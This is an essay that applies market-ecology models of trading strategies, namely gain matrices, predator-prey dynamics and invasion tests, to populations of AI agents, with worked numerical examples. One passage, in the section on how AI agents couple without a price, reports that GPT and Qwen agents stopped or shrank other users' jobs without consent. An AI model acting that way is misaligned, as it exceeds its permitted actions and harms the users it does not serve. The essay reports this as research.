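# The ecology of trading algorithms as a model for populations of AI agents

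## Trading strategies as species, and AI agents as a population

Market ecology applies concepts from biology to financial markets. It treats a trading strategy as a species and the capital invested in the strategy as the size of that species' population. Profits increase a strategy's capital and losses reduce it. Because all strategies trade at the same prices, each affects what the others earn. The mathematical version comes from *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, which J. Doyne Farmer wrote in several drafts between 1994 and 2000. Farmer is a physicist who had worked at Prediction Company, a trading firm whose computers made every decision without human intervention.

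AI agents now trade as well. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Where many agents meet, in a market or elsewhere, one agent's actions change another's results, much as one fund's orders change another fund's profits. Farmer's model of trading strategies might forecast what such a population will do, since its equations require only rules that affect one another's earnings and a resource that follows those earnings. But the model may not fit AI agents, because people design them, copy them and switch them off, often for reasons unrelated to what the agents earn.

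### How strategies meet in a market

A trading strategy is a rule that turns information into trades. Farmer writes it as a function that takes past prices and any other information the trader uses, and returns a position, the number of shares the trader wants to hold. The order is the difference between that position and the current one, so if the trader holds 300 shares and the rule calls for 500, the order is for 200. The rule doesn't have to be a good one. *Modeling Markets* (Shalizi, 2000), a plain-language account of Farmer's work, contrasts this with standard economics, which starts from what each trader wants and derives the best way to get it.

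Buy and sell orders rarely match. A market maker fills the gap by selling when others on balance want to buy, and buying when they want to sell. *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a 2011 review by Farmer and Spyros Skouras for the British government's Foresight project, compares the job to a bank's currency counter. The bank sells euros to a British traveller at one rate, buys them from a French traveller at a slightly lower one, and keeps the difference as its fee. Stock exchanges used to appoint their market makers, but on electronic exchanges any trader can do the job, and can use a program to do it.

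In Farmer's model the market maker also sets the price. Buying pushes it up and selling pushes it down, and this change in price is the order's market impact. The rule is

$$\log P_{t+1} - \log P_t = \frac{\omega}{\lambda}$$

where $P$ is the price, $\omega$ is the net order of all the traders together, and $\lambda$ is the liquidity, the order size that would multiply the price by $e$ (about 2.7). If $\lambda$ is 100 million dollars, a net purchase of one million raises the price by about 1 per cent. Farmer derives the formula from a single requirement, that two orders in succession should move the price exactly as far as one order of their combined size. It is only an approximation, as Farmer says. But it shows how strategies interact at all. Traders in the model never deal with each other directly. Each one pushes the price, and each one trades at a price that the others have pushed.

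Market ecology challenges the theory of efficient markets. A market is efficient with respect to some body of information if nobody can use that information to make abnormal profits. If a large group of buyers thinks a stock is too cheap, for example, their buying raises the price until it no longer is. There is a good deal of truth in this theory. Shalizi notes that prices look very nearly random and that hardly anyone beats the market average for long. But *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) points out that the theory, taken literally, undercuts itself, because if no profits remain, nobody has a reason to do the trading that keeps prices right.

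So some inefficiency has to survive, though how much is a matter of judgment. *How market ecology, leverage and network dynamics explain market malfunction* (Farmer, 2021) quotes the economist Fisher Black, whom it presents as a believer in efficient markets. Black thought prices were within a factor of two of fundamental value 90 per cent of the time. Even that estimate leaves large inefficiencies, which in market ecology are the food that trading strategies live on.

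Scholl and colleagues build their model market from three strategies that recur throughout this literature:

- Value investors estimate what a stock is worth, here from its dividends, then buy when the price is below the estimate and sell when it is above.
- Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen, in the expectation that recent movements will continue for a while.
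- Noise traders stand for non-professionals who trade mostly because they need cash or have cash to place. They pay some attention to value, but not much.

### Farmer's table of correspondences

Farmer sets out the comparison with biology term by term:

| Biological ecology | Financial ecology |
|---|---|
| species | trading strategy |
| individual organism | trader |
| genotype | the strategy written as a function |
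| phenotype | the buying and selling that results |
| population | capital |
| external environment | prices and other information |
| free energy | money |
| niche | a possible flow of money |
| plants | strategies with some use other than profit |
| animals | speculators |
| selection | capital allocation |
| mutation and recombination | creation of new strategies |

Farmer puts the most weight on the rows that compare a strategy to a species and its capital to a population, because the equations he derives for the growth of capital have the same form as the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of how interacting populations grow and shrink. He includes some other rows, such as the one that compares money to free energy, to provoke thought.

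Even the species row needs some defence, because no equivalent of a breeding barrier stops two strategies from blending. Strategies still seem to cluster. In the Foresight review, Farmer and Skouras cite a commercial database that sorts thousands of hedge funds into eleven styles, and the pressure on managers to stay within a style that investors recognise.

In the population row, a strategy's population is the capital invested in it, so the number of traders hardly matters. Ten traders who each put a million dollars into the same strategy move prices as far as one trader who puts in ten million.

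In Farmer's model, the traders who place orders tend to lose money as a group, because each of them pushes the price up when buying and down when selling, and the market maker collects what they lose. Their capital would run down to zero without new money, so a lasting market needs a source of money outside itself. That money can come from dividends or from people who trade for reasons other than profit, such as reducing a risk or selling assets because they need to spend the money. These traders bring money into the market as plants bring in energy from the sun, and speculators live on it as animals live on plants. In Shalizi's version, the plant is a saver who buys on one date and sells on a fixed later date, whatever the price.

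Farmer and Skouras give a larger example, involving mutual funds, in their work for Foresight. A fund that wants to hold each stock at a fixed share of its portfolio must sell the stocks that have risen and buy those that have fallen. Its orders push both prices back, which makes the reversal predictable. Pairs traders look for stocks that normally move together but have drifted apart. Ahead of the fund, they buy the one that fell and bet against the one that rose. Pairs traders earn higher returns when funds rebalance more, but the funds do worse as pairs trading increases.

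This is a predator-prey relation because the first party gains from the second's presence and the second loses from the first's. Farmer classifies every pair of strategies by such gains and losses, which he collects in a table called the gain matrix. In competition, each party loses from the other's presence, as two trend followers do when they look back over similar stretches of time. In mutualism, both gain, and Farmer remarks that it is surprising his equations allow this.

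Parasitism is missing from his list because its signs match those of predation. The parasite gains and the host loses. Unlike a predator, a parasite repeatedly takes a small amount from a host that survives and keeps supplying it. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know how much the losing side loses and whether it stays in the market.

### Populations of agents, and teams

An agent population here is a set of many AI agents whose actions affect one another's results. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, receives its earnings and can withdraw it. The market model fits a population run by thousands of operators, with one agent each, far better than a population run by a single operator.

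Bracket22 is an investment firm with one human member, Brian Kelly, who trades his own money. *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes its four agents. Desmond tests quantitative strategies, Steffi reads technical signals, Doocy criticizes the others' reasoning, and Houston gathers the results for Kelly, who makes the final decision. All gains and losses go to one account, so Doocy isn't preying on Desmond when it refutes one of Desmond's proposals. In Farmer's terms, the whole firm is a single trader, and its agents are more like the organs of an animal than rival animals.

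If the same four agents belonged to four operators, each trading their own money, every profit one made by anticipating another would be a real transfer between operators. The agents could still behave alike, however, because the four operators might well have chosen the same underlying model.

### How far AI agents trade in late 2026

In the 1990s, Prediction Company already relied on computers that traded without human approval. Farmer and Skouras, writing for Foresight in 2011, described the trading programs of the time as fixed rules of thumb for narrow tasks, and expected anything more intelligent to remain a long way off. Fifteen years later, customers of several brokers can have a general-purpose language model trade in their accounts and instruct it in ordinary English.

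The largest set of figures comes from the American broker Robinhood (2026), which in May let technically minded customers connect their own agents to its trading platform. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day. That figure is not a count of trades, because a tool use can be a request for market data. On 29 September, Robinhood announced agents built into its own app that need no technical skill, "coming soon" to eligible US customers. An agent can access only the money in its dedicated account, and the customer approves each trade unless they turn that setting off. Many more customers could use agents, since *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) puts the broker's total at about 29 million.

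*Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026) reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has also let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from customers' accounts since June, within limits the customer sets, and that the German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform too. Roberts also lists eToro and Public. Standard Signal, a New York hedge fund, goes further and has AI handle every trade. *No human in the loop* (Knab, 2026) reports that the fund is opening to investors and gives its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the variability of returns, as above 3. A ratio that high would be outstanding, but the figure comes from the fund itself.

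Large institutions are more cautious. Professional traders told St. Clair (2026) that they expected to keep their jobs for a while because of human relationships and the risk of rogue agents (*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

For now, agents trade mainly for private customers and a few small firms, and many still wait for a person's approval. Going by Farmer's table, we can infer little from the number of accounts (150,000) about whether agents already move prices until we know how much capital the accounts hold and how similar their strategies are.

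### Ecology and evolution

Farmer's table pairs selection with capital allocation, and selection has a precise meaning. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

1. Variation: individuals in the population differ.
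2. Differential propagation: different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open, so his argument covers anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, whether through genes, culture or something else. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster.

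Trading strategies can meet these conditions. They differ, their returns differ, and traders who reinvest their profits put them back into the same rule, which serves as inheritance. AI agents can meet them too, but each condition then depends on people's choices. In the demonstration that Roberts watched, a Robinhood customer could pick from three models, so most of the variation among agents would have to come from customers' instructions. Inheritance can be perfect because software can be copied exactly. Operators and the companies that supply them decide which agents propagate. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly argues that people will, at least at first, decide which AI systems receive computing resources and so which lineages grow.

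Two kinds of change are easy to run together here. Ecology, in the narrow sense, concerns the changing numbers of given types. Evolution concerns change in the types themselves. The model of Scholl and colleagues is pure ecology. Its three strategies follow the same formulas for 200 simulated years, and only their capital changes. Over one time step the rule is

$$\frac{\Delta W_i}{W_i} = f\,\pi_i$$

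where $W_i$ is the capital of strategy $i$, $\Delta W_i$ is the amount it gains or loses in that step, $\pi_i$ is the strategy's return and $f$ is the rate of reinvestment. With $f = 1$ a strategy simply keeps its profits, so a 10 per cent return turns 100 dollars into 110. With $f = 2$ the good result also draws in outside money, and 100 becomes 120. No new strategy can ever appear. Farmer gives the title "Evolution" to a chapter that covers both processes, the flow of capital among existing strategies and the arrival of new ones, so his vocabulary is looser on this point.

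Selection can be part of either ecology or evolution. Moving capital from a losing trading rule to a winning one changes only how much capital each rule has. Selection contributes to evolution when new variants keep appearing and the winners serve as the starting point for the next round. AI agents can compete hard without evolving if their operators restore the same version every morning, because no later version then descends from the day's winners.

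The distinction matters for forecasting because an ecological forecast takes the list of types as fixed. That was a fair assumption for the trading programs of 2011, whose rules changed over years to decades by Farmer and Skouras's estimate. It is less reasonable for AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that training can update an artificial agent efficiently and that its software can be rewritten almost arbitrarily, without the limits that slow natural selection. An agent may also pass on what it has learned during use, which is Lamarckian inheritance, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how this changes the speed of adaptation. In one night, a company could replace the model behind every account it serves. The accounts, their owners and their capital would stay the same, but a forecast based on the previous week's trading would describe agents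 that are no longer in use.

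## How strategies gain and lose from one another

In Farmer's model, as long as the list of strategies stays fixed, each strategy's average profit is a sum of contributions, one from every strategy in the market, including itself. These contributions show which strategies prey on which. The derivation needs only the price rule and some bookkeeping.

### From orders to profits

If the liquidity $\lambda$ is still 100 million dollars and a trader, S, buys a million dollars' worth of stock when nobody else is trading, the market maker fills the order at the new price, about 1 per cent higher. When S later sells, the order pushes the price back down, and S receives the old price. The round trip costs S about 10,000 dollars. Practitioners call this loss market friction, and it is the main cost of trading for large traders.

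Now suppose a second trader, A, knows in advance what S will do.

| Step | A's order | S's order | Price compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buys $0.5 million | none | +0.5% |
| 2 | none | buys $1 million | +1.5% |
| 3 | sells $0.5 million | none | +1.0% |
| 4 | none | sells $1 million | 0 |

A buys at 0.5 per cent above the starting price and sells at 1 per cent above it, which earns about 2,500 dollars. S buys at 1.5 per cent above the starting price and sells at the starting price, so it loses 15,000 dollars instead of 10,000. The market maker collects the other 12,500.

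To get from one episode to a long-run average, Farmer starts with the profit over a single time step, which is the position a trader holds at the start of the step times the change in price. By the price rule, that change is the sum of everybody's orders divided by $\lambda$, and each order is a change in somebody's position. If $x_{i,t}$ is the position of strategy $i$ at time $t$, measured in money, the profit of strategy $j$ from trading is therefore

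$$g_{j,t} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \left(x_{i,t}-x_{i,t-1}\right)x_{j,t-1}$$

Averaged over time, each term of the sum becomes a difference between two correlations:

$$\langle g_j\rangle \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i G_{i\to j}+\mu_j, \qquad G_{i\to j}=\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\left[\rho_{ij}(1)-\rho_{ij}(0)\right]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of strategy $i$'s position, which measures how large its positions are. The lagged correlation $\rho_{ij}(1)$ is between $i$'s position now and $j$'s position one step earlier, and $\rho_{ij}(0)$ is the correlation between their positions at the same moment. The last term, $\mu_j$, covers dividends and price changes caused by news rather than trading.

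The numbers $G_{i\to j}$ make up the gain matrix, where the arrow points from the strategy that causes the effect to the strategy that receives it. Farmer's superscripts are in the same order, but the subscripts of Scholl and colleagues are in the reverse order, so comparing the two works requires swapping the rows and columns of one table.

A strategy gains from another strategy, S, by anticipating it and loses by resembling it. A trader who buys at the same time as S pays a price that S has helped to raise, while one who bought a step earlier already holds the stock when S raises its price. The effect of imitation therefore depends on its timing. Farmer points out that traders lose when others run the same strategy alongside them, but gain if they announce a position they have already taken and others follow.

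Standard theory leaves out how strategies affect one another's profits. In *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008) list price taking as the first assumption of general equilibrium theory, meaning that each agent is too small to affect prices. If that were strictly true, no strategy could gain or lose through another's orders.

### A predator and its best size

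Suppose S trades indefinitely and its position fluctuates with a variance of 1. The correlation between positions is 0.5 one step apart and 0.25 two steps apart. At every step, A takes $c$ times the position that S will take one step later. There are no dividends and no news. Profits are in units of $1/\lambda$, so if a position of 1 means a million dollars and $\lambda$ is still 100 million, a profit of 1 means 10,000 dollars per step.

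| Effect | Lagged term minus same-time term | Contribution to profit |
|---|---|---|
| of S on A | $c - 0.5c$ | $+0.5c$ |
| of A on itself | $0.5c^2 - c^2$ | $-0.5c^2$ |
| of S on itself | $0.5 - 1$ | $-0.5$ |
| of A on S | $0.25c - 0.5c$ | $-0.25c$ |

A gains from S and S loses from A, so their relation is predator-prey. At $c = 0.5$, A earns 0.125, S loses 0.625 and the market maker earns 0.5. In dollars, A makes 1,250 per step on a typical position of half a million. The three results add up to zero because no money enters from outside.

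Without A, S would lose 0.5 and the market maker would earn it. At this size, A's profit equals the extra loss it causes S. If A doubles to $c = 1$, its profit falls to zero, while S's loss rises to 0.75, all of which the market maker earns.

A's total profit, $0.5c - 0.5c^2$, rises and then falls as A grows, because what A takes from S is proportional to A's size, while the cost of A's own impact grows with the square of its size. Profit peaks at $c = 0.5$, and Farmer calls the capital at this peak the strategy's carrying capacity. But ecologists usually use the term for the population at which growth stops, which would be $c = 1$ here.

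The peak is hard to hit in practice. Farmer, writing as a former trader, says that even the best traders struggle to estimate their market impact and can easily be off by a factor of two. In this example, a trader who overshoots by a factor of two earns nothing.

A also needs a good forecast of S's next position. The table's figures are for a perfect forecast. Suppose instead that the forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with that position, and that its errors are unrelated to S and as persistent as S's positions. A's gain from S is then $0.25c$, the best size drops to 0.25, and the profit at that size is about 0.03, a quarter of the most A could make with a perfect forecast.

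### From profits to changing capital

So far each strategy's size has been fixed. To let it change, Farmer writes a strategy's position as its capital times a rule that doesn't depend on capital, so that a trader with twice the money holds twice the position. The contribution of strategy $i$ to strategy $j$ is then proportional to the capital of both. Some of the profit goes back into the strategy, and money may also arrive for reasons that have nothing to do with profit. If capital changes slowly, the result is

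$$\frac{dc_j}{dt}=a_j c_j\left[\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \tilde g_{i\to j}\,c_i+\mu_j\right]+\gamma_j$$

where $c_j$ is the capital of strategy $j$ and $a_j$ its reinvestment rate. The coefficient $\tilde g_{i\to j}$ is the gain-matrix entry for one unit of capital on each side, $\mu_j$ is now also per unit of capital, and $\gamma_j$ is the inflow of outside money. Apart from that inflow, these are the generalized Lotka-Volterra equations, in which each species' growth rate depends on a weighted sum of all the populations.

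The original Lotka-Volterra equations describe one predator and one prey, and their best-known result is a cycle. When foxes are scarce, rabbits multiply. Foxes then have plenty to eat and multiply too, until they kill rabbits faster than rabbits breed. The rabbits decline, the foxes starve, and the cycle starts again, repeating indefinitely in the simplest version of the equations.

We shouldn't expect a pair like S and A to behave this way. In the simplest fox-and-rabbit equations, rabbits don't hold each other back, and neither do foxes. In Farmer's market, every strategy's trades move the price against it and reduce its profit, and with only two strategies this damps the cycle until both settle down. With more strategies the equations allow lasting cycles and chaos, and Farmer mentions experiments with Shareen Joshi in which the capital of several strategies seemed to move chaotically.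 Scholl and colleagues consider it an open question whether real markets have such cycles.

Predation through prices can also occur under other price rules. In *Market Ecology, Pareto Wealth Distribution and Leptokurtic Returns in Microscopic Simulation*, Solomon and Levy describe a simulated market with no market maker, where the price is whatever makes demand equal to a fixed supply of shares. Their traders expect recent returns to repeat, and the groups differ in how many past returns they remember. Traders who remembered 10 returns ended up with all the wealth when they faced traders who remembered 14. When the other group remembered 26, the two groups took turns holding most of the wealth. When it remembered 36, both groups survived, and the one with the longer memory held 70 to 80 per cent.

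The labels in that work differ from Farmer's. Solomon and Levy call the second case competition because the lead alternates between the groups, but by Farmer's signs it is closer to mutualism, since each group does well while the other sets the rhythm of prices.

### Why the system needs outside money

Suppose S and A both reinvest and nobody adds money. S loses to its own impact and to A, so its capital can only shrink. A grows only while it is smaller than S, so once S shrinks below it, A shrinks too. The capital of both falls towards zero, and the market maker ends up with all of it. The claim that a lasting market needs something like plants rests on this calculation.

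Now let S be such a plant, with owners who replace whatever it loses. S's capital stays at 1, and A's follows

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{a}{\lambda}\left(0.5c-0.5c^2\right)$$

This is logistic growth. A expands quickly at first, slows, and levels off at $c = 1$, where it no longer makes a profit. S's owners then pay 0.75 per step, all of it to the market maker.

If A stops at 0.5 instead, it keeps earning 0.125, and its return per unit of capital is half what a very small A would earn. Farmer finds the same for a single predictable price movement. One trader who maximises profit removes half of the movement, while one who reinvests blindly removes all of it. Several traders in the same niche shrink the movement further even when each maximises profit, because none of them takes into account the losses they cause the others. Farmer thinks it isn't obvious whether profit maximisation or blind reinvestment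 is closer to the truth.

AI agents need outside money for an even simpler reason, which is that each one incurs computing costs whether or not it earns anything. If agents traded only with one another, these costwould drain the population's money even if some agents profited at the expense of others. Someone outside the population has to pay for the agents' services or lose money to them. The agents' operators then decide whether to spend the earnings on more agents.

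### Invasion by a small newcomer

The equations also give a quick test of whether a new strategy can enter a market. The test, which Farmer borrows from population genetics, is whether the newcomer makes a profit when it has too little capital to noticeably affect prices. If it does, its capital grows and it invades. Strategy A passes because its own impact is negligible at that size, and it earns 0.5 on each unit of capital.

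Farmer gives the example of a trend follower who enters a market of value investors. Suppose the value investors' capital is a tenth of the liquidity, and the price rises by 1 per cent by chance. The stock now looks expensive to them, so they sell, and the price drops by 0.1 per cent. That makes it look slightly cheaper, so they buy, and the price rises by 0.01 per cent. A trend follower who saw the first rise needs one step to place an order, so they miss the drop and hold the stock during the second rise. The gain is only a hundredth of the original movement, but it is positive on average, so the trend follower can invade the market.

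Trend followers can also invade one another, but only by looking back over a shorter period. If the market contains trend followers that compare the current price with the price 100 steps ago, a newcomer that looks back 50 steps makes about the largest profit possible, while one that looks back more than 100 steps loses money.

The test covers only the start of an invasion, when the newcomer is rare. To find the size at which the newcomer stops growing, we also need to know its own impact and how the established strategies change as it grows.

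### The assumptions behind the equations

The equations depend on four simplifications: price impact proportional to the order, impact that lasts, slow reinvestment and stable correlations.

Price impact is proportional to order size only for small orders. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) studied every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Investors usually split a large order into many small ones, so Sato and Kanazawa added the pieces together and measured how far each total moved the price. The price moved roughly with the square root of the order's total size, so an order four times as large moved it only about twice as far. Across 2,299 measurements on liquid stocks, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method.

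Farmer had already cited evidence that price impact grows less than proportionally with order size. If it grows with the square root of size, the cost of a trader's own impact grows as size to the power 1.5. That is still faster than the gain from anticipating others, so profit still peaks and then falls, though at a different size. However, the exact split into pairs no longer holds. Under a square-root rule, two equal orders that arrive together move the price 1.4 times as far as one, so how much A's order costs S depends on who else is trading.

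Farmer also assumes that a price change lasts until new orders reverse it. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data that identify individual traders, finds that the effect of a single order fades with the square root of time, so about half as much remains after four times as long. If so, a trader like A would have to sell soon after S buys.

Slow reinvestment matters because the equations use average profits, and an average means little if capital changes greatly during the measurement. The correlations also cannot be quite constant, since more capital changes prices and prices change what the strategies do. Farmer found this effect relatively weak in numerical experiments, but Scholl and colleagues found it so strong in their model that they call the simple Lotka-Volterra equations a poor approximation there.

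Biologists have found similar limits to the Lotka-Volterra equations. *Accuracy of the Lotka-Volterra model fails in strongly coupled microbial consumer-resource systems* (Mustri, Duan and Pawar, 2025) compares them with a fuller model in which microbes compete for nutrients and feed on each other's by-products. When the microbes affect each other strongly, the Lotka-Volterra equations misrepresent which communities can exist and whether they are stable. *Lotka-Volterra pairwise modeling fails to capture diverse pairwise microbial interactions* (Momeni, Xie and Shou, 2017) examines pairs of species that affect each other through chemicals and finds that no single equation describes all of these interactions. The right equation depends partly on whether the chemical is used up or can act repeatedly.

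Price is an intermediary like those chemicals. We can add up the contributions pair by pair in Farmer's market because the price rule is linear, but a population of AI agents that affect each other through something other than price may have no such rule.

### What could couple AI agents in place of a price

The first difference Farmer lists between markets and biology is that price has no obvious counterpart in nature. Everyone in a market sees nearly the same price at nearly the same moment. Traders are affected by each other's orders through the price, and they also learn about those orders from it. Many AI agents work outside markets, where they affect each other through servers, calendars and customers, and they may have to learn about each other's actions from something else.

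*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that shared a resource but served different users in four simulated settings: an overnight budget of computing tokens, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code before a deadline, and a group order or booking. In the token setting, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single agent that served all the users.

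Competition explains only part of that gap. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents could also interfere with each other directly, which Farmer's traders cannot do. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. A gain matrix for this setting would need to account for this interference as well as for scarcity.

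A queue couples agents in a different way from a price, because it has a threshold. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had language-model agents choose between two simulated servers. At the last decision in one of the experiments, nine agents still had a job to finish, the first server could take six jobs and the second could take two. If $m$ agents chose the first and $b$ the second, the number of completed jobs was

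$$\min(m,6)+\min(b,2)$$

Agents that choose the first server don't affect one another until their number exceeds its capacity of six. A seventh agent lowers everyone's chance of being served there from certainty to six in seven. In Farmer's market model, by contrast, every order moves the price a little. A gain matrix measured while the server was within capacity would show no interaction, so it would be useless once demand exceeded capacity.

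Invasion analysis still works here, though. In all 24 runs where Claude Haiku 5.5 agents knew that the first server could recover and saw proof that it had, all nine agents chose it. Six of their jobs went through while the second server stood idle. An agent that switched to the second server would have raised its chance of getting its job through from two in three to certainty. The idle server is a niche, so a strategy of avoiding the crowd could invade the population.

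Going over capacity can also hurt everyone at once. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a shared resource, such as energy or bandwidth. If too many ask, all who asked lose, so one extra request can turn every other requester's gain into a loss. Agents that requested at random, at a rate matched to capacity, would overload the resource in 26 to 31 per cent of rounds. Smaller language models overloaded it in 54 per cent of rounds and larger ones in 73 per cent, although the two groups of runs differed in more than model size.

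These cases involve only one of the two terms in Farmer's formula. The purest example is the minority game, in which an odd number of players each pick one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Farmer remarks that this game contains only the same-time term, so players gain by choosing differently from most of the others at that moment and gain nothing by moving first.

Even so, a stronger strategy can invade and then outgrow its niche. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, mix players who run a weaker model with players who run a stronger one. Suppose each weaker player leans towards one side with probability $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, and each stronger player picks the opposite side with probability $q$. The stronger players win on average until their share of the population passes

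$$f^*=\frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon+2q-1}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, that share is a quarter. If they exceed it and keep following the same rule, they become the majority themselves and lose.

A pilot with 11 players roughly fits this. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small and noisy advantage over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six they did worse than the weaker model. With so few players and one pair of models, the exact threshold is uncertain. Chong and colleagues also found the same reversal when they replaced the stronger players' choices with a shared rule that ignored the crowd, so acting alike is enough to cause it, whether or not the players read their opponents well.

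Information can also couple agents, though unlike a server slot, it isn't used up when an agent reads it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two identical roads that become slower as more drivers use them. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Although the roads and their capacity were the same in both cases, measurements of how much the agents delayed each other under the first message would have been wrong under the second.

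Operators can also bring back the price. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tests language-model agents in an auction called the Kelly mechanism, where the price of a unit is the total of all bids divided by the capacity. Suppose 100 hours of computing are for sale and the bids add up to 200 dollars. An hour then costs 2 dollars, and an agent that bid 20 dollars gets 10 hours. If a newcomer bids 50 dollars, the price rises to 2.50 dollars and the same 20 dollars buys 8 hours. As in Farmer's market, every bid affects every other bidder a little, with no threshold. But bidders who allow for their own effect on the price can waste up to a quarter of the value that the best allocation would give.

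Competition for customers is probably much like competition for a server slot, since a customer who hires one agent for a job is lost to all the others. A reader's attention is easier to share out, so competition for it is probably closer to the auction, with each additional message taking a little from the rest as each additional bid does.

None of this is enough for one agent to prey on another as A preys on S. A profits because S's later purchase raises the value of something A already holds and can sell. An agent that reaches a server early may get its job done, but later arrivals don't raise the value of its place. But if agents can book appointments, tickets or computing time and resell the bookings, an agent that predicts the others' demand can buy before them and sell to them later.

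## Why predator and prey can change places

In Farmer's equations, the effect of one strategy's capital on another's rate of return is a fixed number. A strategy that preys on another when both are small therefore preys on it at every size. Scholl and colleagues replaced the price rule behind this result and found that the relation between two strategies can change as capital moves between them. Biologists call an ecosystem density dependent when the way it works depends on the sizes of its populations. In a market, density dependence means that returns and relations between strategies depend on how much capital each strategy holds.

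### A market with two assets and three strategies

The model market has a bond, which pays 1 per cent a year at a fixed price, and a stock, whose dividends have a volatility of 6 per cent a year. One time step is roughly a day. Value investors, trend followers and noise traders divide their money between the two assets, and the model treats each group as a single fund.

Value investors estimate the stock's worth from past dividends. They can borrow heavily, with a leverage limit of eight, compared with one for the other two strategies. Trend followers compare the last two prices. They can exploit a slight persistence in dividend changes, which the value investors' formula ignores. Noise traders multiply the value investors' estimate by a random factor that drifts away from one and slowly returns, losing half of any deviation in about six years.

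Prices form by market clearing, as in Solomon and Levy's simulation, settling where demand matches a fixed supply of shares. Under Farmer's rule, an order of a given size always moves the price by the same percentage, but under market clearing its effect depends on who takes the other side. A sale hardly moves the price when value investors hold most of the capital, because a small fall attracts a lot of buying, but it moves the price much further when they hold little. Scholl and colleagues describe Farmer's rule as a linear approximation to market clearing that suppresses density dependence.

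They first mapped this dependence by switching off reinvestment and keeping each strategy's share of the capital constant. They averaged the returns over many long runs, then did the same with other shares. Each strategy generally earned the most when it held a small share of the capital. All three earned 2.05 per cent a year when noise traders held about 43 per cent of the capital, value investors 34 per cent and trend followers 23 per cent. That was only slightly more than the 2 per cent from buying and holding the stock.

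Scholl and colleagues call this mix the efficient equilibrium, though they use the term loosely. The value investors' returns varied more than the noise traders' (6.8 against 4.1 per cent a year), so investors who care about risk would not be indifferent between the two strategies. Successive price changes also became uncorrelated only when trend followers held about 40 per cent of the capital. At 23 per cent, past prices should still have some predictive value.

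### What a little extra capital does

The community matrix, a tool from ecology, records how much each strategy's return changes when a little capital is added to each strategy in turn:

$$G_{ij}=\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial w_j}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the average return of strategy $i$ and $w_j$ is strategy $j$'s share of the capital. The model has no formula for returns that one could differentiate, so Scholl and colleagues estimated the entries by simulation. They changed one strategy's capital slightly, measured the returns again, and divided the change in return by the change in capital. At the equilibrium they found:

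| Effect on the return of | More noise-trader capital | More value-investor capital | More trend-follower capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise traders | −0.89% | +0.89% | +0.82% |
| value investors | +26.6% | −10.6% | +22.4% |
| trend followers | +11.1% | +15.2% | −19.3% |

These rates look large because they are per unit of capital share. If we read them as annual returns, the value investors' return rises by about 0.22 percentage points, from 2.05 to 2.27 per cent, when the trend followers' share of the market's capital rises by one percentage point.

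Each strategy lowers its own return as it grows, an effect called crowding. Crowding is more than twenty times as strong for trend followers as for noise traders, who trade mostly at random and respond less to prices. All the other entries are positive, so every pair is mutualistic. This result surprised Scholl and colleagues at first. Their explanation is that any strategy that outgrows its equilibrium share creates an inefficiency that the other two can profit from. They do not know whether a richer set of strategies would behave the same way.

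They then repeated the measurement where noise traders held 26 per cent of the capital, value investors 55 per cent and trend followers 19 per cent:

| Effect on the return of | More noise-trader capital | More value-investor capital | More trend-follower capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise traders | −0.46% | +0.40% | +0.36% |
| value investors | +8.94% | −0.77% | −1.89% |
| trend followers | +6.81% | +6.87% | −9.65% |

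Trend followers and value investors used to help each other. Trend followers still gain from value investors but now harm them, which makes trend followers the predator and value investors the prey, even though neither strategy has changed its rule.

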